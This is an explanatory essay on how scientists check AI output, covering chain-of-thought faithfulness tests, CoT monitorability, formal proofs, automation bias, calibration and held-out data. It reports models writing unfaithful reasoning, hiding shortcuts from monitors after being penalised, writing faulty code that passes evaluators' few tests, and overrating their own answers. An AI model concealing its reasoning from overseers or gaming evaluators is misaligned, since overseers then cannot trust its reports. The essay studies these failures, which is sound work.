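Some researchers think hint tests make models look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that notes can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might prompt a model to look again at option C and find a good reason for choosing it, and that reason would be a real part of the explanation. No short text can list every influence on an answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a different problem, that the same model can give different answers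 to the same question. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the 10,276 switches may have been due to chance, although the randomness setting was at zero to limit this.

Still, scientists often tell an agent what result they expect, which is close to what the test does. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, such instructions changed what agents concluded from the same data.

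The results also suggest that notes with no mention of a hint may be weak evidence that no hint decided the answer. Suppose a stray hint decides one answer in ten. If the notes mention the hint in 70% of those cases, then hints decided 0.03/0.93, or about 3%, of the answers whose notes don't mention one. If the notes mention it in only 25% of those cases, the share is 0.075/0.975, or nearly 8%, which is only slightly below the original 10%. Notes that do mention a hint are much stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to invent one.

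### Newer models

Tests that use hints detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. Davies and Bearman describe two others. In the first, the model needs to write notes to work out the answer, but the notes don't describe how it does so. Researchers test for this by deleting or altering parts of the notes and checking whether the answer changes in the way the wording would suggest. In the second, the model carries information in its exact choice of words that a normal reader can't see, so rewording the notes without changing their meaning makes the answers worse. No leading developer publishes results for all three kinds.

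The results that developers do publish are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by reading its notes. The model can also do many more tasks without writing notes. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models but still wrote legible, informative notes. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful notes in its audits, although less often in its more powerful models. These are mostly the companies' own tests, and outsiders can't easily repeat them.

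OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models' written reasoning will reveal less as models improve, partly because better models can do more of the work without writing it out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that penalising shortcuts in a model's written reasoning made the model mention them less often, but does not show that the model took fewer.

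### Explanations as predictions

Another way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps predict the model's answers to similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model read a short profile of a patient with chest pain, decided whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it.

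The researchers express the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. So the explanations contained information about how the models decide, but even the best left nearly two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

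Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. A reader who relied on its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

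Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanation was a better guide to its behaviour than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as a sign that models have some self-knowledge. *From Plausible to Actionable* says such explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection. Both could be right, because a model's general habits, such as giving a lot of weight to age, could shape both its decisions and its explanations without the model observing its own computation. Such an explanation would help predict how the model treats patients in general, but would be less reliable as an account of why it reached a particular diagnosis.

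### Exploding stars and camera faults

Astronomers have tested AI's written explanations on real observations. A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky repeatedly, and software subtracts an old image from the new one. A bright spot that remains may be an exploding star, but it is often a fault, such as a cosmic ray streak. Surveys usually sort the spots with classifiers, which are often more than 98% accurate but typically return a single number without reasons.

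Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025), in *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models* (*Nature Astronomy*), gave this task to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each of three surveys, they wrote instructions and supplied 15 examples, each with a new image, an old image, the difference between them and an astronomer's explanation. Gemini then labelled each candidate "real" or "bogus", gave a reason and rated how interesting the candidate was. Its labels were right for 93.4% of candidates from the MeerLICHT telescope, 94.1% from Pan-STARRS and 91.9% from ATLAS (the sky survey, not the particle detector). On MeerLICHT images, it missed about 1% of the real objects, but about one in eight of the candidates it labelled real was bogus.

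Twelve astronomers then read Gemini's explanations for 200 MeerLICHT candidates and scored them from 0 (a complete hallucination) to 5 (perfectly coherent). The average score was above 4 ("almost entirely correct"), and for about 120 candidates all the raters gave the same score. Explanations of correct labels tended to score higher than those of wrong labels.

These scores are useful because they measure how well the text describes the images. If Gemini describes a spot as round and absent from the old image, an astronomer can check this against the images, which nobody can do with a bare number. But the scores can't show that Gemini labeled the spot "real" because it was round. Even if Gemini would have given the same label to an elongated spot in the same place, the astronomers would still have scored this explanation highly, because the spot they saw was round.

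Gemini's instructions give a concrete reason for this worry. They list the label first and the explanation second, and the astronomers' examples use the same order. If Gemini followed that order, it wrote the label before any of the explanation. The examples also showed Gemini how an astronomer's reasons should sound, so it could be expected to give good reasons however it chose the label. A direct test would be to edit the images, for instance by stretching the round spot into a streak, and see whether the label changed as the explanation implied. The astronomers' ratings did not include such a test.

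Stoppa and colleagues also had Gemini score its own explanations, and the labels were often wrong when the scores were low. Adding a few of the low-scoring cases to the examples raised accuracy on MeerLICHT images to about 96.7%. The gain may be smaller on new images, because the added cases came from the same collection they used to measure accuracy.

Self-scoring has worked less well on a harder task. In *AstroAlertBench*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort 1,500 alerts from another survey into five classes and to score their own reasoning on a scale taken from Stoppa and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave itself an average of 4.89 out of 5 but got only 41.9% right. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model, gave itself about 4.0 and got 60.6% right with its notes switched on. The classes are hard to tell apart from a single alert, and human experts got only about 31% right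 on a small subset. But only a few of the 13 models and settings gave scores that helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

An AI's stated confidence has a similar weakness. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?*, Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label 43,677 possible dwarf galaxies and give a confidence level and an explanation for each. It did well on clear cases and recognised 55 of 57 known dwarf galaxies. But it reported high confidence for only 135 of the 12,599 candidates it labelled as dwarfs, too few to help astronomers decide where to look next. Running the model ten times on the same candidate didn't produce a reliable confidence estimate either.

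### Does it matter where an argument came from?

An AI's written record can expose many mistakes even if it doesn't accurately show how the AI reached its answer. Researchers have learned much of what they know about how agents fail by reading what the agents wrote, including the many cases in which an agent collected evidence and never used it. OpenAI said publicly that its system for monitoring notes would probably have caught a serious incident involving its agents if the system had been running. Incomplete notes are still worth reading, but the absence of a warning doesn't prove that nothing went wrong.

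People also give reasons that aren't the real ones. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. Scientific papers, too, often present a neat line of reasoning that nobody followed in the laboratory. Other scientists still accept a paper if its argument is sound, and it seems fair to treat an AI's argument the same way.

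This reply works very well for proofs. A proof contains everything that supports its conclusion, so a reader can check each step without knowing whether the author found the proof by insight, by luck or by a method the author misremembers. Similarly, when Claude explains 36 + 59 by carrying the 1, the explanation shows that the total is 95, even though Claude computed it another way.

It works much less well for a pattern in data, because there the evidence depends partly on how somebody found the pattern. Suppose an agent reports that one molecule differs between treated and untreated mice, with a p-value of 0.03, and explains that it tested this molecule because of its role in metabolism. If that is true and it was the only test, the result is fairly good evidence. But suppose the agent tested 20 unrelated molecules, picked the one with the lowest p-value and thought of metabolism afterwards.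 Even if the treatment did nothing, the lowest of 20 p-values would be 0.03 or less about 46% of the time. The report could be identical in both cases, and every statement about the molecule and its role in metabolism could be true.

The same goes for a classifier that has to work on new data. An astronomer can confirm that a spot is round, but whether Gemini's labels will stay accurate with a different camera depends on which features of the images Gemini uses. If it relies on a quirk of the present images, its labels could start to fail even if all its explanations are accurate descriptions.

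A research agent's code can show part of how the agent reached its answer, since running that code produced the numbers in its report. A complete log would show the other 19 tests, but not whether the agent chose its interpretation because of the data, something it remembered from training, or a remark in the user's instructions.

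## Can experts check the answers, and do they?

A complete log of 20 tests is useful only if somebody reads it and knows that running that many tests makes a low p-value more likely to turn up by chance. Fields differ greatly in how much work a proper check takes and in what the checker still doesn't know afterwards.

### What a check takes

Mathematicians can check a long argument most reliably by writing it in a formal language such as Lean and having a computer confirm every step. Specialist teams used to need years to do this for landmark theorems, according to Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. Their AI agents, under human supervision, took 63 days to write 126,367 lines of Lean for a core theorem in quantum complexity theory. The project also corrected side conditions and error bounds in the published proof.

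The computer cannot check whether the formal statement is the theorem people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious translation into Lean uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", and in Lean the natural numbers include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the translated statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

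That kind of slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For around 38 of those, according to the post, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

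To rule this out, an expert has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of those definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof goes through. This argument is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but the proof would also go through if the statement were too weak.

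Even running the check can be difficult. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled only after Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Rerunning the code for a data analysis is usually quick and will catch invented numbers or results that nobody can reproduce, but not a mistake in the method. Redoing the analysis independently, as the outside scientists did for Kosmos, is a better check, but it requires someone who knows the method. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who cannot program and therefore cannot properly check a result that rests on a simulation, however plausible an AI makes it sound. But such researchers also have a lot to gain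 from agents. Matej Balog, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says that scientists can suddenly do things they couldn't do at all before, such as building software for their own data.

Many people will check a sample instead. Suppose a report makes 25 claims and five are wrong, which is about the error rate for Kosmos. A scientist who checks five claims at random has a 71% chance of finding at least one error. On average, the check finds only one of the five errors, so the scientist learns that the report is unreliable but not where the other errors are. If only one claim is wrong, the scientist will miss it four times out of five, and the report's conclusion may depend on that claim.

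A predicted protein function takes much longer to check, because a biologist has to order the DNA, get cells to make the protein, purify it and test whether it does what the AI predicted. A negative result may only mean that the protein folded badly or lacked a partner molecule. Even if the protein works as predicted in a test tube, it may behave differently in an organism.

| Type of answer | What a check requires | Typical cost and delay | What can remain uncertain |
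|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Running the proof checker, and reading the statement and its definitions | Computer time, plus days or weeks of a specialist's attention for a hard theorem | Whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem |
| Data analysis | Rerunning the code, then repeating the analysis independently | Often hours for the rerun; days or more for an independent analysis | Whether the method suits the question, and whether the pattern holds in new data |
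| Predicted protein function | Making the protein and testing it | Weeks or months, plus materials and laboratory staff | Whether the protein does the same thing in a living organism |

The times in the table are rough and apply only if a suitable checker is available. For some of the hardest results, very few people in the world are qualified to check them.

### What scientists do with the answers

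In OpenAI's study of academic scientists, Liao and colleagues also counted how often the scientists followed up by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. On average, they did so after about a third of requests. Within the same type of task, they followed up more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates of 38% for writing and communication, and 34% for both research software and analysing evidence and theory.

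Follow-ups include requests like "Make this paragraph shorter" and questions about what a term means, which don't check the answer. Writing had the highest follow-up rate of these three tasks, which suggests that many follow-ups are about wording rather than errors. But scientists can check an answer without leaving a trace in the chat, by running the code, opening the cited paper or working through the algebra by hand. The true rate of checking could therefore be well below or well above a third.

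Even when a scientist asks a model "are you sure?", the answer comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. In the astronomy tests, few models were good at evaluating their own reasoning. Asking can still help, because models sometimes correct themselves, but it isn't an independent check.

The higher rate for expert requests is also hard to interpret, because scientists may take more care with difficult tasks, or ChatGPT may answer difficult requests less well and so need more correction. In its announcement of the findings by Liao and colleagues, OpenAI says that scientists "stay involved" after delegating tasks. That is fair, but staying involved does not necessarily mean verifying the results.

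*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) relays other limits of the study from a report in *Nature*. To protect the scientists' privacy, software sorted the messages and the researchers didn't read them, so nobody could check the sorting by hand. The participants had signed up for a programme offering free access to AI, and were presumably keener on it than their colleagues.

These scientists do seem to spend real effort on checking. Of the 251 who also answered a survey, 45.4% named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, making it the most common one. This figure doesn't show how many errors the checking caught, and neither do the checking times that scientists reported to Codreanu and colleagues.

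Some scientists also use AI to check other people's work. More than a quarter of those in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, found this somewhat worrying because many journals restrict or ban the use of AI in peer review. A journal editor who receives a report from a named expert will normally assume, perhaps wrongly, that the expert judged the paper.

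### What users of satellite models want to see

Ecologists face a version of this problem with AI output that isn't text. A geospatial foundation model learns from satellite data covering the whole planet and turns each location into a long list of numbers. Researchers can use these lists to map forests, crops or floods with little extra training, but the individual numbers have no obvious meaning. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who said that generating the lists had been easy "but now need to interpret!"

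In a survey of 11 scientists at an international centre for conservation monitoring, ten said they would compare a model's output by eye with high-resolution images. Nine would compare it with field data, and nine would check whether the patterns made ecological or geographical sense. Eight would look at published benchmark scores, and seven would test places where they knew such models had trouble.

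An ecologist can quickly judge from years of experience whether a map makes sense. This catches obvious errors, such as a mangrove swamp on a mountainside, but it is much less useful against plausible ones, and it could lead the ecologist to reject a surprising result that is true. Field data would settle more of these cases, but a survey team can visit only so many places. One respondent added that good data from sources other than satellites are hard to find. If the reference map was made from the same kind of images as the model's training data, the model's map can match it even when both are wrong.

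Ten respondents answered a question about what would matter most for trusting an output enough to publish it or base policy on it. Five chose a clear display of where the model was confident and where it was not, three chose high benchmark accuracy, and only one chose an explanation of the model's reasoning. A field team could use a map of uncertainty to decide where to go first, provided the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

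Several respondents worried about understanding as well as errors. One feared "losing understanding of what is actually happening" and therefore misinterpreting the results. Another described being unable to link patterns to ecological processes. Eleven people from one institution can't represent ecologists in general, but understanding does help with checking. An ecologist who knows why a forest is thinning has some idea of what the map should show next year, which gives them another way to notice when the map is wrong.

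### Experiments on catching errors

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment that tested how well radiologists catch an AI's mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them and had made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

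Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Experience reduced the bias considerably but didn't eliminate it. The radiologists had the scan in front of them and read scans for a living, so neither missing data nor lack of training explains the result.

Unlike a rating on a scale, a language model's answer can come with an argument that persuades the reader. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect of training a language model on human approval, a common step in building chatbots. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Once the model had this training, they approved more of its answers, although the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. In the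 programming task, the model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the few tests people tended to run.

The models in that study are now old, and the judges had little time, but the problem isn't specific to those models. If people reward answers that look right, training will favour whatever makes answers look right, and a plain, confident report is likely to score well whether or not the analysis behind it is sound. Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding answers that pass a program's tests, though this is easier for code and proofs than for the interpretation of a mouse experiment.

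Doctors showed a similar weakness in a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 had taken a course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice on each. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors were experts reading plain text in their own field, so their situation is closer to that of a scientist reading an AI-written report. The result also suggests that a course on the dangers of AI is not enough protection, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

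In the same year, Abel Brodeur and colleagues reported an experiment with scientists themselves. They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave them published social-science papers, with data and code, to reproduce and search for errors. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT, and some had to leave most of the work to it. Teams without AI found on average 0.7 more major errors than teams that could use it, and 1.1 more than teams that had to leave most of the work to it. Unlike the other experiments, this one tested AI as an aid to checking work that people had written. The chatbots of the time were much weaker than today's agents, so the gap may have shrunk or reversed since. The experiment still shows that giving competent checkers AI doesn't automatically make them better at checking.

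Experts in these four experiments never received a simplified report on data they had collected themselves. A biochemist who ran the experiment might know that one freezer failed in March and that two of the mice were siblings, and may spot a mistake no outsider could. But the biochemist has probably also spent two years hoping for a certain result, and may miss errors that favor it. An experiment could separate these effects by giving each laboratory one AI-written report on its own data and another on a colleague's, with the same number of planted errors in each.

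### More than reviewers can read

Checking results is also a bottleneck in mathematics. Thang Luong, who led the development of a mathematics agent at Google DeepMind, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. They form 372 families of results, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and came from about 4,000 problems that the model had attempted. No human author signed them, and about half were unverified when they appeared. If a specialist needed 20 hours to referee each paper, which would be quick for new research mathematics, all 722 would take about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

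*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes running an AI checker on 11 OpenAI papers, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area. The checker reported nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and the researchers who built it say that human experts might have needed substantial effort to find them. A mistake in a proof doesn't always invalidate the theorem, because mathematicians can often repair the step. Specialists still have to decide which of the 11 can be repaired, so the checker helps them use their effort better but doesn't remove the need for it.

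A computer checks the steps of a formal proof, so people only have to read the part that fixes the meaning of the theorem. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, he released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Reading it all at one line a second, day and night, would take a person more than six months, but the part people have to read is comparatively short.

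Checking an answer can be much harder in physics. OpenAI produced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. The written version runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), and there was also a Lean version. OpenAI sent the material to five experts: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross has a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong force, and Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the open problem.

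The committee concentrated on the Lean version. In early November its members were comparing the definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and with the written proof. Three weeks later they published their verdict in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The theorem that OpenAI had first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

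A proof checker like Lean could not have detected either problem. The weak theorem was valid, and Lean doesn't check whether a theorem matches what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, or who had the idea first. The people who could judge this were among the most senior in the field, and they took weeks to deal with a single result.

Douglas and colleagues had kept the material private while they worked, and other researchers objected. At the start of November they had promised to release the Lean proof once they had validated it. By the end of the month they were arguing for a short, fixed delay, so that a result can appear with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they thought the group applying such a rule shouldn't be the one to set it. The committee will release whatever it receives until physicists have discussed the matter. On 25 November it published the rest of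 OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems.

Both policies have drawbacks. Holding results back lets a few people control what everyone else can examine, and it keeps out other specialists who might find an error sooner. Releasing everything at once means other physicists may build on a claim before anyone has checked it. An "unassessed" label reduces that risk only if people include it when they cite the result.

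### Who will do the checking later

The radiologists with the most practice were the best at resisting wrong suggestions. If AI takes over the tasks that give people this practice, the next generation of experts may be less able to check its answers.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested a small part of this in an experiment published in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers to complete a short task using an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). Half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding bugs. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

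Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do well on the quiz, while those who just had it write the code tended to do badly. The subgroups were small, and because participants chose their own approach, the more curious ones might have done better anyway. The result fits the common experience of learning a method by getting stuck while using it.

The gap in finding bugs is the most troubling part for science, because checking an AI's work requires that skill. A doctoral student who lets an agent handle every statistical model may finish a thesis sooner but be unable to tell when the agent has chosen the wrong model. But the experiment measured only what people learned in a single session with an unfamiliar library. It did not show that experienced scientists lose skills they already have, or that the gap lasts. Someone who needed the library every day would probably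 catch up.

Scientists have given up skills before, such as doing statistical calculations by hand, without much harm to science. Heidari and Mohseni argue that in those cases the knowledge moved to other people, such as the statisticians who write the software, who can still answer questions about it. An AI system can take over a task and its checking without any person keeping the knowledge. Heidari and Mohseni propose that early-career researchers carry out their methods and find their own errors without AI until they are competent, and use it more freely after that. Google DeepMind similarly suggests periods of training without agents, for the same reason that mathematics students still prove theorems unaided.

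Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. They found no AI-generated writing in dissertations filed before 2023, but 29% of those filed in 2026 contained it. It was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, many of whom may have wanted help only with the language. Within the same programme and year, graduates with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research, though this may be because students who already planned to work in industry cared less about the prose.

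Supervisors can't tell from generated text in a dissertation who did the analysis, and a student can write badly and still know exactly why a result holds. They also can't rely on students to disclose AI use, since fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations did so. Heidari and Mohseni prefer to test the student's understanding directly. In an oral examination, the student has to explain without the agent's help why they chose one analysis over another and what result would have changed the conclusion.

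## How can an answer be tested without being fully understood?

Scientists can test an AI model without understanding how it works by comparing some of its answers with answers they obtained another way. Similarly, a person can test a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water without knowing how it works. How much the test establishes depends on which answers the scientists compare and whether the model could have been trained on them.

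### Correcting AI labels with a small sample

Suppose astronomers want to know what share of galaxies have spiral arms. They have images of 100,000 galaxies, and their experts have time to examine 400. An AI model can label all 100,000, but if it tends to see arms where there are none, the total will be too high. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to correct the total with the experts' labels. If a label is 1 for "spiral" and 0 for "not spiral", the formula is

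estimate = mean AI label on all the data − mean (AI label − expert label) on the sample

Suppose the AI calls 60% of the 100,000 galaxies spiral. The experts check a random 400 and find that the AI wrongly called 28 of them (7%) spiral and missed 8 spirals (2%). It therefore overcounted by 20 galaxies in 400, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 5 = 55%.

The 95% margin of error combines the uncertainty in both terms:

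margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the AI's errors / 400 + variance of the AI's labels / 100,000)

The error is +1 for 7% of the galaxies, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The variance of the labels is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The margin is 2.9 points, and almost all of it comes from the variance of the error, so more expert labels would narrow it but more AI labels would barely change it.

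The same 400 expert labels alone would give a margin of about 4.9 points, and the experts would have to examine about 1,120 galaxies to reduce it to 2.9. Using only the AI's labels would give a margin of just 0.3 points, but the estimate would be 60%, which is wrong.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on galaxies that volunteers had labelled. To show that more than a fifth have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the AI's help and 449 without it. The saving was smaller in a study of gene activity, which needed 764 measurements instead of 900. In all their tests, treating the AI's labels as correct gave an interval that missed the right answer.

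The method guarantees that, with reasonably large samples, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value, however the AI works. Poor labels only make the interval wider. In the galaxy example, if the AI made equally many errors in each direction, the astronomers would do better to ignore it once it got about a quarter of the galaxies wrong. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), automatically adjusts how much weight the AI's labels get.

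The guarantee assumes that the checked sample represents the rest. Suppose the experts choose bright galaxies because they are easier to judge, and the AI overcounts spirals by only 1 point among bright galaxies. The "corrected" estimate is then 59%, and the researchers can't detect the problem from the 400 labels. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case with house prices. When expensive houses were more likely to be in the checked sample, every method they tried gave biased results, including the one that didn't use the AI. Drawing the sample at random avoids this, and some variants of the method can correct for differences the researchers have recorded, such as brightness.

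The AI must also be checked on a sample it was not trained on. When Song and colleagues broke this rule with a small training set, their 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time for three of the four quantities they estimated. When they kept the two sets of data apart, coverage returned to roughly 90%. This separation can be hard to confirm for a commercial language model, because its training data may have included a public catalogue of labelled galaxies.

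Even when the method works, it corrects only the total. At the error rates in the example, about 7,000 of the 60,000 galaxies the AI lists as spirals aren't spirals, and the method can't identify which ones. An astronomer deciding whether to point a telescope at a particular galaxy needs to know how reliable that galaxy's label is.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

An AI system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims given 90% confidence are true about 90% of the time. Anyone with enough known answers can test this by counting how many of those claims were true. Good calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. If 55% of galaxies are spiral, a program that gives every galaxy a 55% chance of being spiral is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help astronomers tell which galaxies are spiral.

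AlphaFold, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It also gives each amino acid (or residue) a confidence score from 0 to 100. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that this score estimates how closely the prediction matches the real structure.

The grade depends on distances between nearby atoms. Suppose a residue has 20 such distances in the real structure, and the prediction gets 10 of them right to within 0.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), 14 to within 1, 18 to within 2 and all 20 to within 4. The grade is the average of 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, or 77.5. One part of the network learned to forecast this grade by training on proteins whose structures people had already measured.

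A score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. To find out what it does mean, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with structures that crystallographers had measured using X-rays.

| AlphaFold's score | Median error (ångströms) | Residues off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
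| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

The errors grow steadily as the score falls, so a biologist can use the score to decide which parts of a prediction to trust first. But a tenth of the residues with the best scores were still off by more than 2 ångströms, which is longer than a typical bond between two carbon atoms. When crystallographers measured the same protein in two different crystals, the median difference was 0.3 ångströms. An error of 1 ångström may not matter to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it can matter a great deal to a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment.

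*Fold or flop* points out that the score also describes only local accuracy. Both halves of a protein can have high scores and the right shape while the angle between them is wrong.

A model's confidence score is less reliable for unfamiliar inputs. Protein databases contain sequences that entered through errors in gene-finding software and that probably no cell makes. Orr and Bateman (2026), in *Folding the unfoldable 2*, ran several hundred of them through AlphaFold 3. Those of up to 50 amino acids got an average score of about 81, which a biologist would normally take to mean a fairly good prediction. For sequences longer than 100 amino acids, the scores separated real proteins from false ones much better. The score can also be too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* describes low-scoring regions that look mostly correct, though few have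 a measured structure for comparison.

Many networks that predict a quantity provide no confidence score at all. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, propose a way to add a margin of error after training. The trained weights are one setting among many that would fit the data nearly as well. If those other settings give different predictions, the prediction is uncertain. Nobody can explore every combination of a million weights, so the method finds a few combined changes, called directions, to which the training error is most sensitive. It assigns each direction a variance, which sets how far the weights may plausibly move along it:

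variance = 1 / (β × curvature + 1 / prior variance)

Curvature measures how sharply the training error rises along that direction, β sets how much the data count, and the prior variance is how far the weights could vary before the data are considered. The program then shifts the weights at random within these limits, runs the network after each shift and uses the spread of the answers as the margin. It adds directions until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a set of measurements kept out of training.

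Three directions were enough for a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. In the standard Bayesian version, β grows with the amount of data, so the variances shrink. Even with 50 directions, this version's 90% intervals contained only about 60% of the measurements.

The 90% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Edeling and Coveney used the same hundred or so measurements to choose the number of directions and to calculate the coverage. A third set of measurements would make a fairer test. With a small language model that writes chemical formulas, varying the weights in three directions made the output less stable, and the share of valid molecules fell from 87% to 44%. The science writer Highfield (2026) notes in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's false statements.

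### Held-out data and planted signals

Edeling and Coveney's measurements are an example of held-out data, which developers set aside before training and then use to test the model. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on the held-out data.

This protection weakens each time somebody reuses the data. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 classifiers that guess at random between two categories, all on the same 100 held-out examples. The best will score above 60% about five times in six. A research agent can try 100 models in an afternoon, so the final test needs data that the agent cannot reach until it has finished.

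Held-out data can also share a fault with the training data. *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system called HACHI that helped build a prediction model for brain injuries from emergency doctors' notes. An early version relied heavily on whether a note mentioned a brain bleed, but this information had entered some notes only after the diagnostic test that the model was meant to predict. Held-out notes from the same files would have had the same fault, so the model would have passed a test on them.

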